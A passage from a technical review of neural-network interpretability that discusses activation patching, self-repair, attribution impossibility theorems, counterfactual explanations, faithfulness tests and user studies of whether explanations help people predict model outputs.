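Cheng and colleagues tracked these quantities in three image networks, each trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, and in two versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews. In most of the networks, the early and middle layers already had most of the final interactions, along with many that did not last. The later layers mainly removed these extra interactions. Interactions among many features, however, remained incomplete even in late layers.

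This account depends on the classifiers. An interaction that vanishes from a classifier's score may still be present in the layer if the classification no longer requires it. A classifier trained on an early layer may also rely on combinations of features that the network's later layers never use. "Forgotten" interactions are therefore those that the linear classifier at a given depth no longer uses, and the network may use the same information differently.

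Cheng and colleagues call an interaction generalisable if different networks trained for the same task share it. They found that networks shared interactions among few features more often than those among many. Interactions among few features also changed less with slight noise added to the input. The late layers of several networks mostly dropped interactions among many features, so the researchers infer that these layers discard interactions that would not generalise.

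But interactions shared by two networks may not generalise to new data. For example, two tumour classifiers trained on the same images could both learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. Networks may also share some interactions by chance. If two networks each picked half of all possible sets at random, a third of the sets picked by either would be common to both. If each picked 1 per cent, only about 0.5 per cent would be. Interactions among few features were stronger overall, so more of them may have passed the threshold, which would increase the overlap expected by chance.

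Later results only partly support this picture. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning results fit the claim that complex interactions transfer poorly between networks. But complex interactions can still be useful, since models without them did much worse on Enouen and Liu's bird classification task. Late layers can also do more than clean up, as the reversal in one of Tan and colleagues' cross-layer graphs shows.

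### Inputs that two models group differently

Representations can also be compared without a classifier. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for images that one model places close together and another does not. For each image, they rank all the others by distance in each model. If image j is the nearest to image i in model A but only the 101st nearest in model B, the two distances are 1 and 101. They then calculate

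G = tanh( γ · (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B) ),

where γ sets how quickly the result levels off at −1 or 1. Dividing by the smaller distance gives −100 in this case, but only −0.2 for distances of 500 and 600, because neither model considers that pair similar. The method clusters the images by these values and displays small groups that only one model treats as alike.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested their method on two versions of a network that recognised the digits 3, 5 and 8, one with 94 per cent accuracy and the other with 98. A standard method that breaks each representation into recurring patterns produced nearly identical pictures for the two versions. The new method found groups of digits that the weaker version placed together and the stronger one separated. However, they score a method by how often the pairs of inputs it displays are closer in one model than in the other, which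 is almost what their own method selects for. Their method needs only two sets of vectors for the same inputs, so one could also use it to compare two layers, but it would not show whether a difference in grouping affects the output.

### Copying activations from one run into another

Researchers use activation patching to find where a difference between two inputs takes effect in a network. The technique changes the network's internal values while it runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts that differ only in the landmark they mention.

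1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values, the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite some activations at one layer with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for other layers.

Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −6 on the Louvre prompt. If patching changes the difference from 4 to −1, that is a move of 5 out of 10, or halfway. Overwriting every token's hidden state at a layer would always move the difference all the way to −6, because the later layers would then receive nothing from the Colosseum prompt. Researchers therefore overwrite one token's hidden state or one component's output.

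Patching gives causal evidence, but only about the difference between the two prompts. Patching with the Louvre prompt can locate the parts that handle the landmark, and patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt can locate those that handle the language. A part that works the same way on all three prompts, such as one that represents the fact that the answer is a place, will not show up in either comparison.

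Zahedi and colleagues patched the Dallas question with activations from the same question about Oakland. Copying the hidden state at the city's token changed the answer at every layer up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. The pattern was reversed at the last token of the prompt. The information that determines the answer therefore moves from the city's token to the last token at around layer 25.

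They also tried a narrower edit than replacing the whole hidden state, removing only its component along the Jacobian lens's direction for "Texas" and adding one along the direction for "California". At the city's token in layer 21, such swaps produced the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs. At the last token, they did so in at most 8 per cent, although the state was readable there too. The swap there made the model answer the Dallas question with "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model works out the capital from the state only at the city's token. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the edit itself may be at fault. In tests with antonyms and translations, swaps almost never worked, even though copying the whole hidden state usually did. In those tests, however, the lens could not read the words at their own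 tokens, whereas it could read "Texas".

The order in which words become readable can also mislead. For questions about the capitals of countries, swapping the country at the city's token produced the new country's capital in 98 per cent of pairs, which suggests that the model used the country to find the capital. But at the last token, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77 per cent of cases, as if the model had recalled it directly from the city.

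Patching can also support a lens's readings. Gupta and colleagues found that in multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the tuned lens's predictions in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them later. They then copied activations from a sentiment task into such a question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when the activations were copied into early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied into later layers. The change came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

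### What a patch can miss

The results of patching depend on which run supplies the activations. Copying activations from the clean run, which gives the right answer, into the corrupted run, which doesn't, tests whether they are sufficient to restore that answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary for it. The table shows the effect of patching only one of two components that feed the output.

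| How the components combine | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| The output needs both | no effect | breaks the answer |
| Either is enough | restores the answer | no effect |

Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. A successful patch in a late layer also doesn't show that the layer produced the answer on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by copying "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" in one layer and recognising the combination with a neuron in the next. Restoring that neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already includes the result of the earlier step. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that how success is measured and how the input is corrupted can change the conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that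 some corruptions make models behave abnormally.

Later layers can also hide the effect of disabling a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that the compensation in that work was about 70 per cent, so disabling a component that had added 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed such self-repair across several model families and sizes. It varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrected, so disabling a useful component would appear to help.

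Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything is repaired. Suppose one component adds 10 and a later one always subtracts 70 per cent of that, for a total of 3. Disabling the first removes both the 10 and the −7, so the output falls by 3. The output would also fall by 3, from 10 to 7, if the later component were idle until the first was disabled and then added 7. Disabling the first component completely can't distinguish these cases, but weakening it gradually can. A later component that always subtracts should subtract proportionally less as the first weakens, while a backup should stay idle until the weakening reaches some threshold.

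Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. They varied the signal λ in one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's preference for the right answer, from its normal value of 1 through 0, where it no longer distinguished true from false, to −1, where it indicated the opposite. They modelled the contribution of a later neuron or similar unit as a straight line:

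E(λ) = own + γλ.

For example, a unit with an own part of 1 and a γ of −3 would contribute −2 normally, 1 when the signal is removed, and 4 when it is reversed. Of the 81 units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well.

This is good evidence that some apparent repair occurs because existing suppression is lifted. That may not explain all apparent repair, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and studied mainly one task. The distinction affects how to interpret a patch. If the suppression was always present, 3 is the component's correct net effect. If a backup became active instead, 3 understates the component's contribution.

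A patch may have no effect for other reasons too. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states to detect whether a language model had seen a document during training. Replacing the last token's hidden state at one layer barely changed the detector's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding noise to all tokens across layers 25 to 31 lowered accuracy by 0.021, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues suggest that later layers recover from a patch at a single position. But the noise affected more tokens as well as more layers, so the patch may have had little effect because the information was also available elsewhere.

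### Differences between texts that look like differences in depth

Researchers also disturb early or late layers while a model processes two kinds of text, and compare the losses in accuracy. If disturbing the early layers, relative to the late ones, reduces accuracy more on mathematics than on encyclopedia articles, they may conclude that early layers specialise in mathematics. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a result can instead come from the tokens the model has to predict.

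Let D be the loss of accuracy after a disturbance. Their measure is

[D_early(maths) − D_early(articles)] − [D_late(maths) − D_late(articles)],

and a positive value suggests that early layers matter more for mathematics. They moved the output of each layer in the first or last third of the network 20 per cent of the way towards its average, and scored predictions of the token three places ahead. The mathematics came from solutions to school problems and the articles from Wikipedia.

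| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.025 | 0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.043 | 0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.042 | 0.716 | −0.013 |

All three models appear to show early specialisation in mathematics only when whitespace is counted, and the result changes sign when it is left out. In the mathematical solutions, the space before a number is often a separate token, so whitespace makes up 8 to 10 per cent of the tokens to predict, compared with less than 3 per cent in the articles. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70 to 91 per cent of positions in the solutions, whatever the right token was, so their accuracy on whitespace there rose from about 2 per cent to between 79 and 95 per cent. Disturbing the late layers therefore looked harmless for mathematics, which made disturbing the early layers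 look worse by comparison.

Repeating the experiment on other models would not have exposed the error, since the texts' shares of whitespace are similar across models. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each type of token and recalculating the total with the same mixture of token types for both texts. With the Wikipedia mixture, the effect became negative for Qwen and Llama but stayed slightly positive for Gemma, where even a small share of whitespace outweighed everything else.

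Predicting three tokens ahead is an unusual test. Li and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction, with a different disturbance, and found a small positive effect for content words in five models. The effect shrank to about zero once they accounted for how many content words the undisturbed models predicted correctly. The models predicted more of them in the mathematical solutions, so they had more correct predictions to lose there.

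The same problem could affect comparisons made with a lens. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation become predictable in earlier layers than nouns and verbs do. If one text has more function words than another, it would therefore seem to need fewer layers, even if the model processed each type of word the same way in both.

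## Whether attribution scores can answer counterfactual questions

Computing attribution scores usually takes far less computation than searching for counterfactuals, but the scores don't in general show how the output responds when a feature changes. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, predictions of this response from the scores can be no better than random guesses.

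### Two models with the same scores

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness, called efficiency earlier, means that the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. Linearity means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

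The function from the earlier examples, f = x₁ + x₁·x₂², shows how the proof works. At (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, add a term that depends only on x₁:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂² + 10·x₁·(2 − x₁).

The new term is zero at the baseline, where x₁ is 0, and at the input, where x₁ is 2. Completeness therefore gives x₁ a score of zero for this term, and linearity means that adding the term leaves the original scores unchanged. So the Shapley values are 11 and 9 for both functions, and integrated gradients give 8 and 12 for both. But the functions respond in opposite ways to a small change in x₁.

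| x₁ (with x₂ = 3) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 18.9 |

Someone who sees only the scores must give the same answer for both models when asked whether raising x₁ slightly would raise the output, but the right answer is yes for f and no for g. Answering at random doesn't help. Someone who answers yes with a probability of 0.8 is right 80 per cent of the time for f and 20 per cent for g, so the two rates add up to 100 per cent, as they would for a coin toss. The same problem affects practical tasks, such as advising people how to reverse a decision or finding out whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

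### What the theorem leaves open

This worst-case result shows that any way of reading the scores fails for some model, not that most trained networks behave like g. It also applies only to the form of SHAP that fills in absent features without regard to the present ones.

Linear models avoid the problem because their slopes are constant. If x₁ has a score of 8 and lies 2 above its baseline, its weight must be 4, so raising it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.4. Plain gradients also avoid the problem, since they aren't complete. At (2, 3), the gradient for x₁ is 10 for f and −10 for g, which is correct for tiny changes. For large changes, gradients can be badly wrong. Extrapolating g's gradient to x₁ = 0 gives a predicted rise in output from 20 to 40, but the output actually falls to 0.

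The simplest way around the theorem is to change the input and run the model again. A single run at x₁ = 2.1 tells f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for answering counterfactual questions by repeated evaluation. The number of runs depends on the question and the accuracy required, but a question about one specific change needs only one extra run. An attribution can still help choose which changes to try.

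A separate impossibility result concerns correlated features. Suppose two columns of a table, a and b, always have the same value. The models 2a and 2b then make identical predictions on this data, but the first depends only on a and the second only on b. When one model replaces the other, a ranking of the features must change, be wrong about one of the models, or leave a and b tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. ("Complete" here refers to ranking all the features, not to the sum of their scores.) Averaging the scores over many models makes them stable but no longer orders the features within a correlated group. An attribution can still be right about one particular model. The result matters to an applicant whose lender may retrain, because raising a alone would help under the first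 model and do nothing under the second.

### Scores that add up to a measured effect

Completeness is an advantage when the question is what happens if a whole set of features disappears. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, ask how much less likely a language model's response becomes when someone masks chosen tokens of the prompt all at once. They keep the response fixed, replace the chosen tokens with the token that marks the end of a text, and compute

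ΔF = Σ log p(yₜ | original prompt, earlier response tokens) − Σ log p(yₜ | masked prompt, earlier response tokens),

where the sums run over the response tokens yₜ. DeltaTrace divides this difference among the masked tokens. Those with positive scores support the response, and those with negative scores count against it.

Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace compares the runs on the two prompts and works backwards through the network once. It uses the slope between the two runs instead of the gradient at the original input. If a unit's input goes from a₀ to a₁ and its output from h₀ to h₁, the slope is (h₁ − h₀)/(a₁ − a₀). When the network multiplies two values that both change, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the average of the other over the two runs.

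For f, the two runs are at (2, 3) and (0, 0). In the product of x₁ and x₂², multiplying the change in x₁ (2) by the average of x₂² (4.5) gives 9, and multiplying the change in x₂² (9) by the average of x₁ (1) also gives 9. The separate term x₁ adds 2 to the score for x₁, so the scores are 11 for x₁ and 9 for x₂. These equal the Shapley values, but computing them doesn't require running the model on every subset of inputs.

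As with relevance propagation, the scores depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. If it multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₂ again, the scores become 6.5 and 13.5. The total of 20 is measured from the model, but the individual scores depend partly on the rule for dividing it. DeltaTrace also gives f and g the same scores, so it can't show how either responds to a small change.

However, the method is fast and covers every chosen token. It took 11.4 seconds in total to explain 16 responses by Qwen3-8B, compared with 12.2 seconds for FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. Erasure would need a separate run for each token.

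Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. Their deletion test masks the highest-scoring tokens in 20 steps and measures the likelihood of the original response after each step. If the ranking is good, the likelihood falls early, so a smaller area under the likelihood curve is better. DeltaTrace had the smallest area on 10 of the 13 tasks. The table compares it with FlashTrace on five of them. "Evidence found" is the percentage of tokens marked in advance as relevant that the method ranked in the top 10 per cent. For HotpotQA, it is the percentage of questions for which the method found all the supporting facts within 30 per cent of the text.

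| Task | Area: FlashTrace | DeltaTrace | Evidence found: FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving two values of one key | 0.069 | 0.060 | 53.5% | 77.8% |
| Retrieving the values of eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | | |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | | |

The deletion test favors DeltaTrace because both mask tokens with the end-of-text token and score the same response. The evidence test doesn't have this bias, but it gives higher scores to methods that find what people consider relevant. On the task with eight keys, a different method scores better on each test.

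Even a perfect score on the deletion test would leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. If two passages each contain the answer, masking either one alone may change little, but each receives a share of the drop from masking both. Because ΔF is computed on a fixed response, it also doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

### Several questions about the same generated text

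A language model's own words become part of its input as it writes, which makes the question "why did it write this?" ambiguous. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes that every attribution should state five things: the score it explains, what it holds fixed, which part of the output it explains, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

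In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens are scored, integrated gradients attribute "noir" mainly to "Le chien est", because these words make an adjective likely. If the French words are held fixed and only the prompt tokens are scored, integrated gradients attribute "noir" mainly to "black". A third version scores the prompt tokens for their effect on the whole French sentence.

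To measure the effect, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model, as it answered 120 factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of the total absolute score, the question 25 per cent, the general instructions 10 per cent, and formatting tokens the remaining 36 per cent. Restricting the scores to the prompt changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, 56 per cent of their top five tokens.

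Rankings also changed with the quantity explained. Rankings for a token's probability and for its logarithm had a correlation of only 0.47. At a single input, the two gradients differ only by a constant factor, so they would give the same ranking. But integrated gradients averages gradients along a path where the probability changes, so using the logarithm changes how much each part of the path counts.

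Nguyen warns against taking a high score for the model's own words as a sign that the prompt didn't matter. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact and most of the score falls on the preceding words of the summary. The source document may still have contributed to the error by influencing those words, because the scores explain only the next word, given everything already written. Restricting the scores to the document would measure only how it affected the invented fact with the rest of the summary held fixed. To find out what the model would write from an altered document, one has to let it write a new summary.

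Some of the differences between Nguyen's rankings may be due to numerical error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and this selection can change suddenly along the path that integrated gradients follow. A function that is 0 on the first half of the path and 5 on the second has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the method would return 0 instead of 5. The median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit was 56 per cent of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Keeping the selection of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap with 200 steps to 17 per cent.

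Nguyen points out that the impossibility theorem assumes completeness, so it doesn't strictly apply to such a model. That is hardly a reason to trust the scores more, because a method that fails to account for a large part of the change it is dividing has no obvious advantage in predicting other changes.

### Can highly scored features change the output?

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, test the scores against counterfactuals directly. They rank features with SHAP or LIME and then search for counterfactuals with either DiCE or the method of Wachter and colleagues, under two kinds of restriction. If the search may change only one feature,

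necessity = counterfactuals found / counterfactuals requested.

A high value means that the original output depended on this feature's value. For sufficiency, the search must leave the feature alone but may change all the others:

sufficiency = share found with every feature free − share found with this feature fixed.

A high value means that the feature's present value is enough to hold the output in place.

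One of their examples shows how the two kinds of importance can differ. A model outputs yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features are 1. With a baseline of zero, the attribution scores for the weighted sum are 0.45 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. Yet changing either feature alone can reverse the decision, by lowering x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49.

The study used 200 test cases from each of three datasets about income or credit. In German credit data with 20 features, changing any one of the three top-ranked features produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30 per cent. Changing the other 17 features produced nearly all of them. Holding a top-ranked feature fixed hardly hindered the search, so its sufficiency was close to zero. In LendingClub, however, a dataset of loans that the lender had already graded, changing LIME's top-ranked feature, usually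 the grade, was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. Sufficiency measured with DiCE still stayed below 20 per cent.

Comparing one feature with 17 is uneven because 17 features offer far more ways to change a prediction. The necessity measure also penalises features with few possible values when the search must find several different counterfactuals. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so it can supply at most one of eight counterfactuals, or 12.5 per cent. The loan grade has seven levels, so it can supply at most six, or 75 per cent. The results for a single counterfactual are therefore more informative.

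Features with higher scores still usually had higher necessity, and the clearest exceptions involved LIME. In a neural network that predicted hospital admissions from 222 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level a nurse had assigned. On the same network, SHAP's ranking followed necessity more closely. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the worst case and the test measured whether changing a feature could reverse the output, not which direction the feature had to move.

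Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals measure necessity, while SHAP and LIME tend to measure sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports the related result that each term in the Shapley formula measures a feature's sufficiency relative to one set of other features. A feature can have high average sufficiency over such sets and still fail a stricter test, in which a search can freely change all the other features.

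*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) discusses another meaning of "necessity", based on probabilities, in which a feature's necessity for an outcome is the share of cases with that outcome that have the feature. If 90 of 100 refused applicants have low incomes, a low income has a necessity of 90 per cent, though raising their incomes might reverse only 30 of the refusals.

### Scores built from counterfactuals

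A search for counterfactuals can also produce importance scores, which Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues compute by counting how often each feature changes in a varied set of counterfactuals. In the German credit data, the two features that changed most often in DiCE's counterfactuals were usually those LIME had ranked 13th and 18th.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, also use the failed attempts. For each input, their method, Counterfactual Importance Distribution, has DiCE produce 50 changed inputs that alter the output and 50 that don't. For each feature, it then estimates how its values are distributed in the two groups, as curves p and q, and computes

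importance = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

Suppose the successful changes have incomes spread evenly from £30,000 to £50,000, and the failed ones from £20,000 to £40,000. Half of each distribution overlaps the other, so the first integral is 0.5, the second is 1.5, and income's importance is 0.67. A feature with the same distribution in both groups scores zero.

Conti and colleagues compared this method with three others by replacing features with their average values. Higher comprehensiveness scores are better, as are lower sufficiency scores, which measure how far the output drops when only the top features remain.

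| Method | Diabetes: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Heart disease: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.54 | −0.13 | 1.80 | 2.21 |
| DiCE | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.24 | 2.72 |
| SHAP | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 2.70 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 2.27 |

CID clearly leads on diabetes and roughly ties with LIME on heart disease. But the heart disease figures can't be right as defined, because an average difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The diabetes result is odd too. The diabetes model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features before converting the sum into a probability. The best order for removing its features ranks them by weight times the feature's value minus its average, starting with the feature that most supports the prediction. These products are the Shapley values of the weighted sum, with the averages as the baseline. No method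 could beat that order in this test, so SHAP's low result probably comes from how the experiment calculated or ranked its scores, for instance by size without regard to sign.

Conti and colleagues also found that CID shared only 46 to 57 per cent of its top four features with the other methods on the diabetes dataset, and took this as a sign that CID offers a complementary view. The dataset has eight features, so two random sets of four would share 50 per cent on average. CID's scores also varied more than DiCE's across repeated calculations. Neither experiment used a neural network.

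Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2026), in *GradCFA*, do use neural networks, though small ones with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Their method searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the original, change few features, resemble real data and differ from one another. During the search, it records the gradient of the output for each feature and computes

importanceᵢ = | (1/T) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ |,

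where the sum runs over the T steps of the search. Integrated gradients also average gradients along a path, but that path ends at the input being explained. GradCFA's search starts from random values and ends at a counterfactual, so it may never pass near the original input. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the effect.

On a credit approval dataset, Sanderson and colleagues compared the counterfactuals themselves with those of three other methods. Lower values are better in all columns except the last two.

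| Method | Size of change | Share of features changed | Distance from real data | Diversity | Confidence in new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCFA | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Wachter | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| DiCE | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CARE | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

GradCFA has the best average over the five measures, but it optimises all five, and Sanderson and colleagues chose its settings using the same test data. The method of Wachter and colleagues does best at making small changes, which it was designed to do.

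To check the importance scores, they fixed one feature at a time and repeated the search. With the top-ranked feature, prior default, fixed, the model's confidence in approval reached only 0.37, so the search failed. It reached 0.54 with income fixed and 0.77 with debt, the lowest-ranked feature, fixed. The scores therefore predict fairly well which features this search needs to change. But a failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. Another method might have found one without changing prior default.

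Having both kinds of explanation is useful here. The importance score shows only that prior default matters. In the example counterfactuals, an applicant with no recorded prior default is approved once one is recorded, which Sanderson and colleagues call counterintuitive. An unsigned score can't show this, and anyone checking the model or the coding of its data would want to know it.

### Why faithfulness scores are hard to compare

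Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same features differently, even for a simple model. The earlier loan model, which scores applicants by 2x₁ + x₂ − 8 and refuses one at (2, 3), is an example. For the last row, we assume that x₂ varies three times as much as x₁ between applicants.

| Test | x₁ | x₂ | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when replaced by 0 | 4 | 3 | x₁ |
| Drop in score when replaced by averages of 1.5 and 1 | 1 | 2 | x₂ |
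| Increase needed for approval | 0.5 | 1 | x₁ |
| The same, relative to how much the feature varies | 0.5 | 0.33 | x₂ |

Every row describes the model correctly. But an attribution method with a baseline of zero would do best in the first test, and one with averages as its baseline would do best in the second. A counterfactual method would do best in whichever of the last two tests used its own measure of distance. DeltaTrace has a similar advantage in its deletion test, as does GradCFA when its own search is used to check its scores. The necessity and sufficiency test of Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it scores methods designed to divide an output among the inputs by whether a search can change that output.

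The changed inputs may also be unrealistic, like the blacked-out images mentioned earlier. Replacing only a patient's glucose level with the average may produce a set of measurements that no patient could have, and few real prompts consist largely of end-of-text tokens. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their masking may bias their results. Tests based on counterfactual search have a similar weakness, because the search may find something like an adversarial example. The test would then count a feature as necessary because of a quirk in the model that no real input triggers.

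Nguyen proposes that a test should change only the features that could receive a score, hold the same things fixed as in the explanation, and measure the same output. A test of how the prompt affected a response should therefore rescore the original response instead of generating a new one. This makes the test fair to the explanation, but methods designed for different questions then need different tests, and their results can't be ranked together.

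A mathematical property such as completeness cannot replace these tests either. Integrated gradients were far from complete on OLMoE, yet their rankings beat random ones for 91 per cent of the explained tokens when Nguyen removed the top-ranked features, and for 78 per cent when Nguyen added them back. The size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 for removal and −0.22 for adding back).

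## Whether the explanations help people predict a model

An explanation can be faithful to a model without helping a reader predict what the model will do next. Researchers check whether an explanation helps by using the simulation tests described earlier. In most of the tests below, a reader sees a model's output for one input and predicts its output for a changed version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The increase in accuracy is called the simulatability gain.

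The earlier loan model, which approves applicants if 2x₁ + x₂ − 8 is at least zero, refused someone at (2, 3). A reader who doesn't know the formula can't predict from attribution scores of 4 and 3 whether the model would approve someone at (2.6, 3). They can predict approval from a counterfactual in which x₁ = 2.5 would have been enough, provided they assume that raising x₁ further wouldn't lead to a refusal. Neither explanation is enough to predict that the model would also approve someone at (2.2, 3.7).

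If readers already predict a model well, an explanation has little room to help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 80 to 86 per cent is a gain of 6 points out of a possible 20, or a normalised gain of 30 per cent.

An explanation can improve how well people predict a model, how satisfied they are with the explanation, or how much they trust the model, without improving the other two. Satisfaction is how much people like the explanation. Researchers measure trust by asking people or by watching how often they rely on the model.

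### Four kinds of explanation for house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested all but satisfaction on 236 people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rather than a neural network. It predicted Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area and construction year.

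Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups, which received no explanations, SHAP scores for the features, single counterfactuals, or counterfactual ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual showed how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at €50,000 less. A single counterfactual gave one value for each feature, while a range gave lower and upper limits separated by a tenth of the feature's full range. All four groups then completed the same three blocks.

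1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's prediction and their group's explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. Afterwards they saw the right answers and the explanation.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price. Accurate estimates raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half of these trials, three of the ten features were hidden.

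The table compares each group with the group that got no explanations. The first column gives the difference in transformed error, in standard deviations, so negative numbers are better.

| Explanation | Error on true price, block 1 | Error on model's prediction, block 2 | Choosing the model, all features shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.097 (p = 0.163) | no significant difference | no significant difference |
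| Single counterfactuals | −0.123 (p = 0.079) | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Counterfactual ranges | −0.164 (p < 0.05) | no significant difference | more often (p < 0.01) |

Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the types of explanation, yet they conclude that ranges are clearly superior to the others. The difference from the control group was significant for ranges and narrowly missed significance for single counterfactuals, which is only weak evidence that ranges are better than single counterfactuals.

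The paper counts the result of block 1 as better understanding of the model, but participants were estimating the true price while seeing the model's prediction. Someone who understood nothing about the model could do well by copying that prediction. Only the second column measures simulation, and no explanation improved it. By then, participants had seen at least 20 explanations, so whatever they had learned from them did not carry over to new houses.

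The third column gives a behavioural measure of trust. Participants who saw ranges handed more decisions to the model, but only when all the features were visible. With three features hidden, every group chose the model in more than half the trials, at similar rates. Relying on the model was usually sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the experiment used one model of fixed quality, so it can't show whether ranges would lead people to rely on a bad model. The participants earned £1.50 for about 25 minutes' work, and some may not have studied the explanations closely.

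### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

A language model can explain its answers in fluent sentences, which may be easier to learn from than a table of house features. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations helped 28 people predict the answers of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Participants read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

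Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions. Hong and Roth made the others by changing the original question, for example from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for 100 questions of each type.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
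| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Context added | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced | 76 | 80 |
| Quantifier changed | 82 | 84 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

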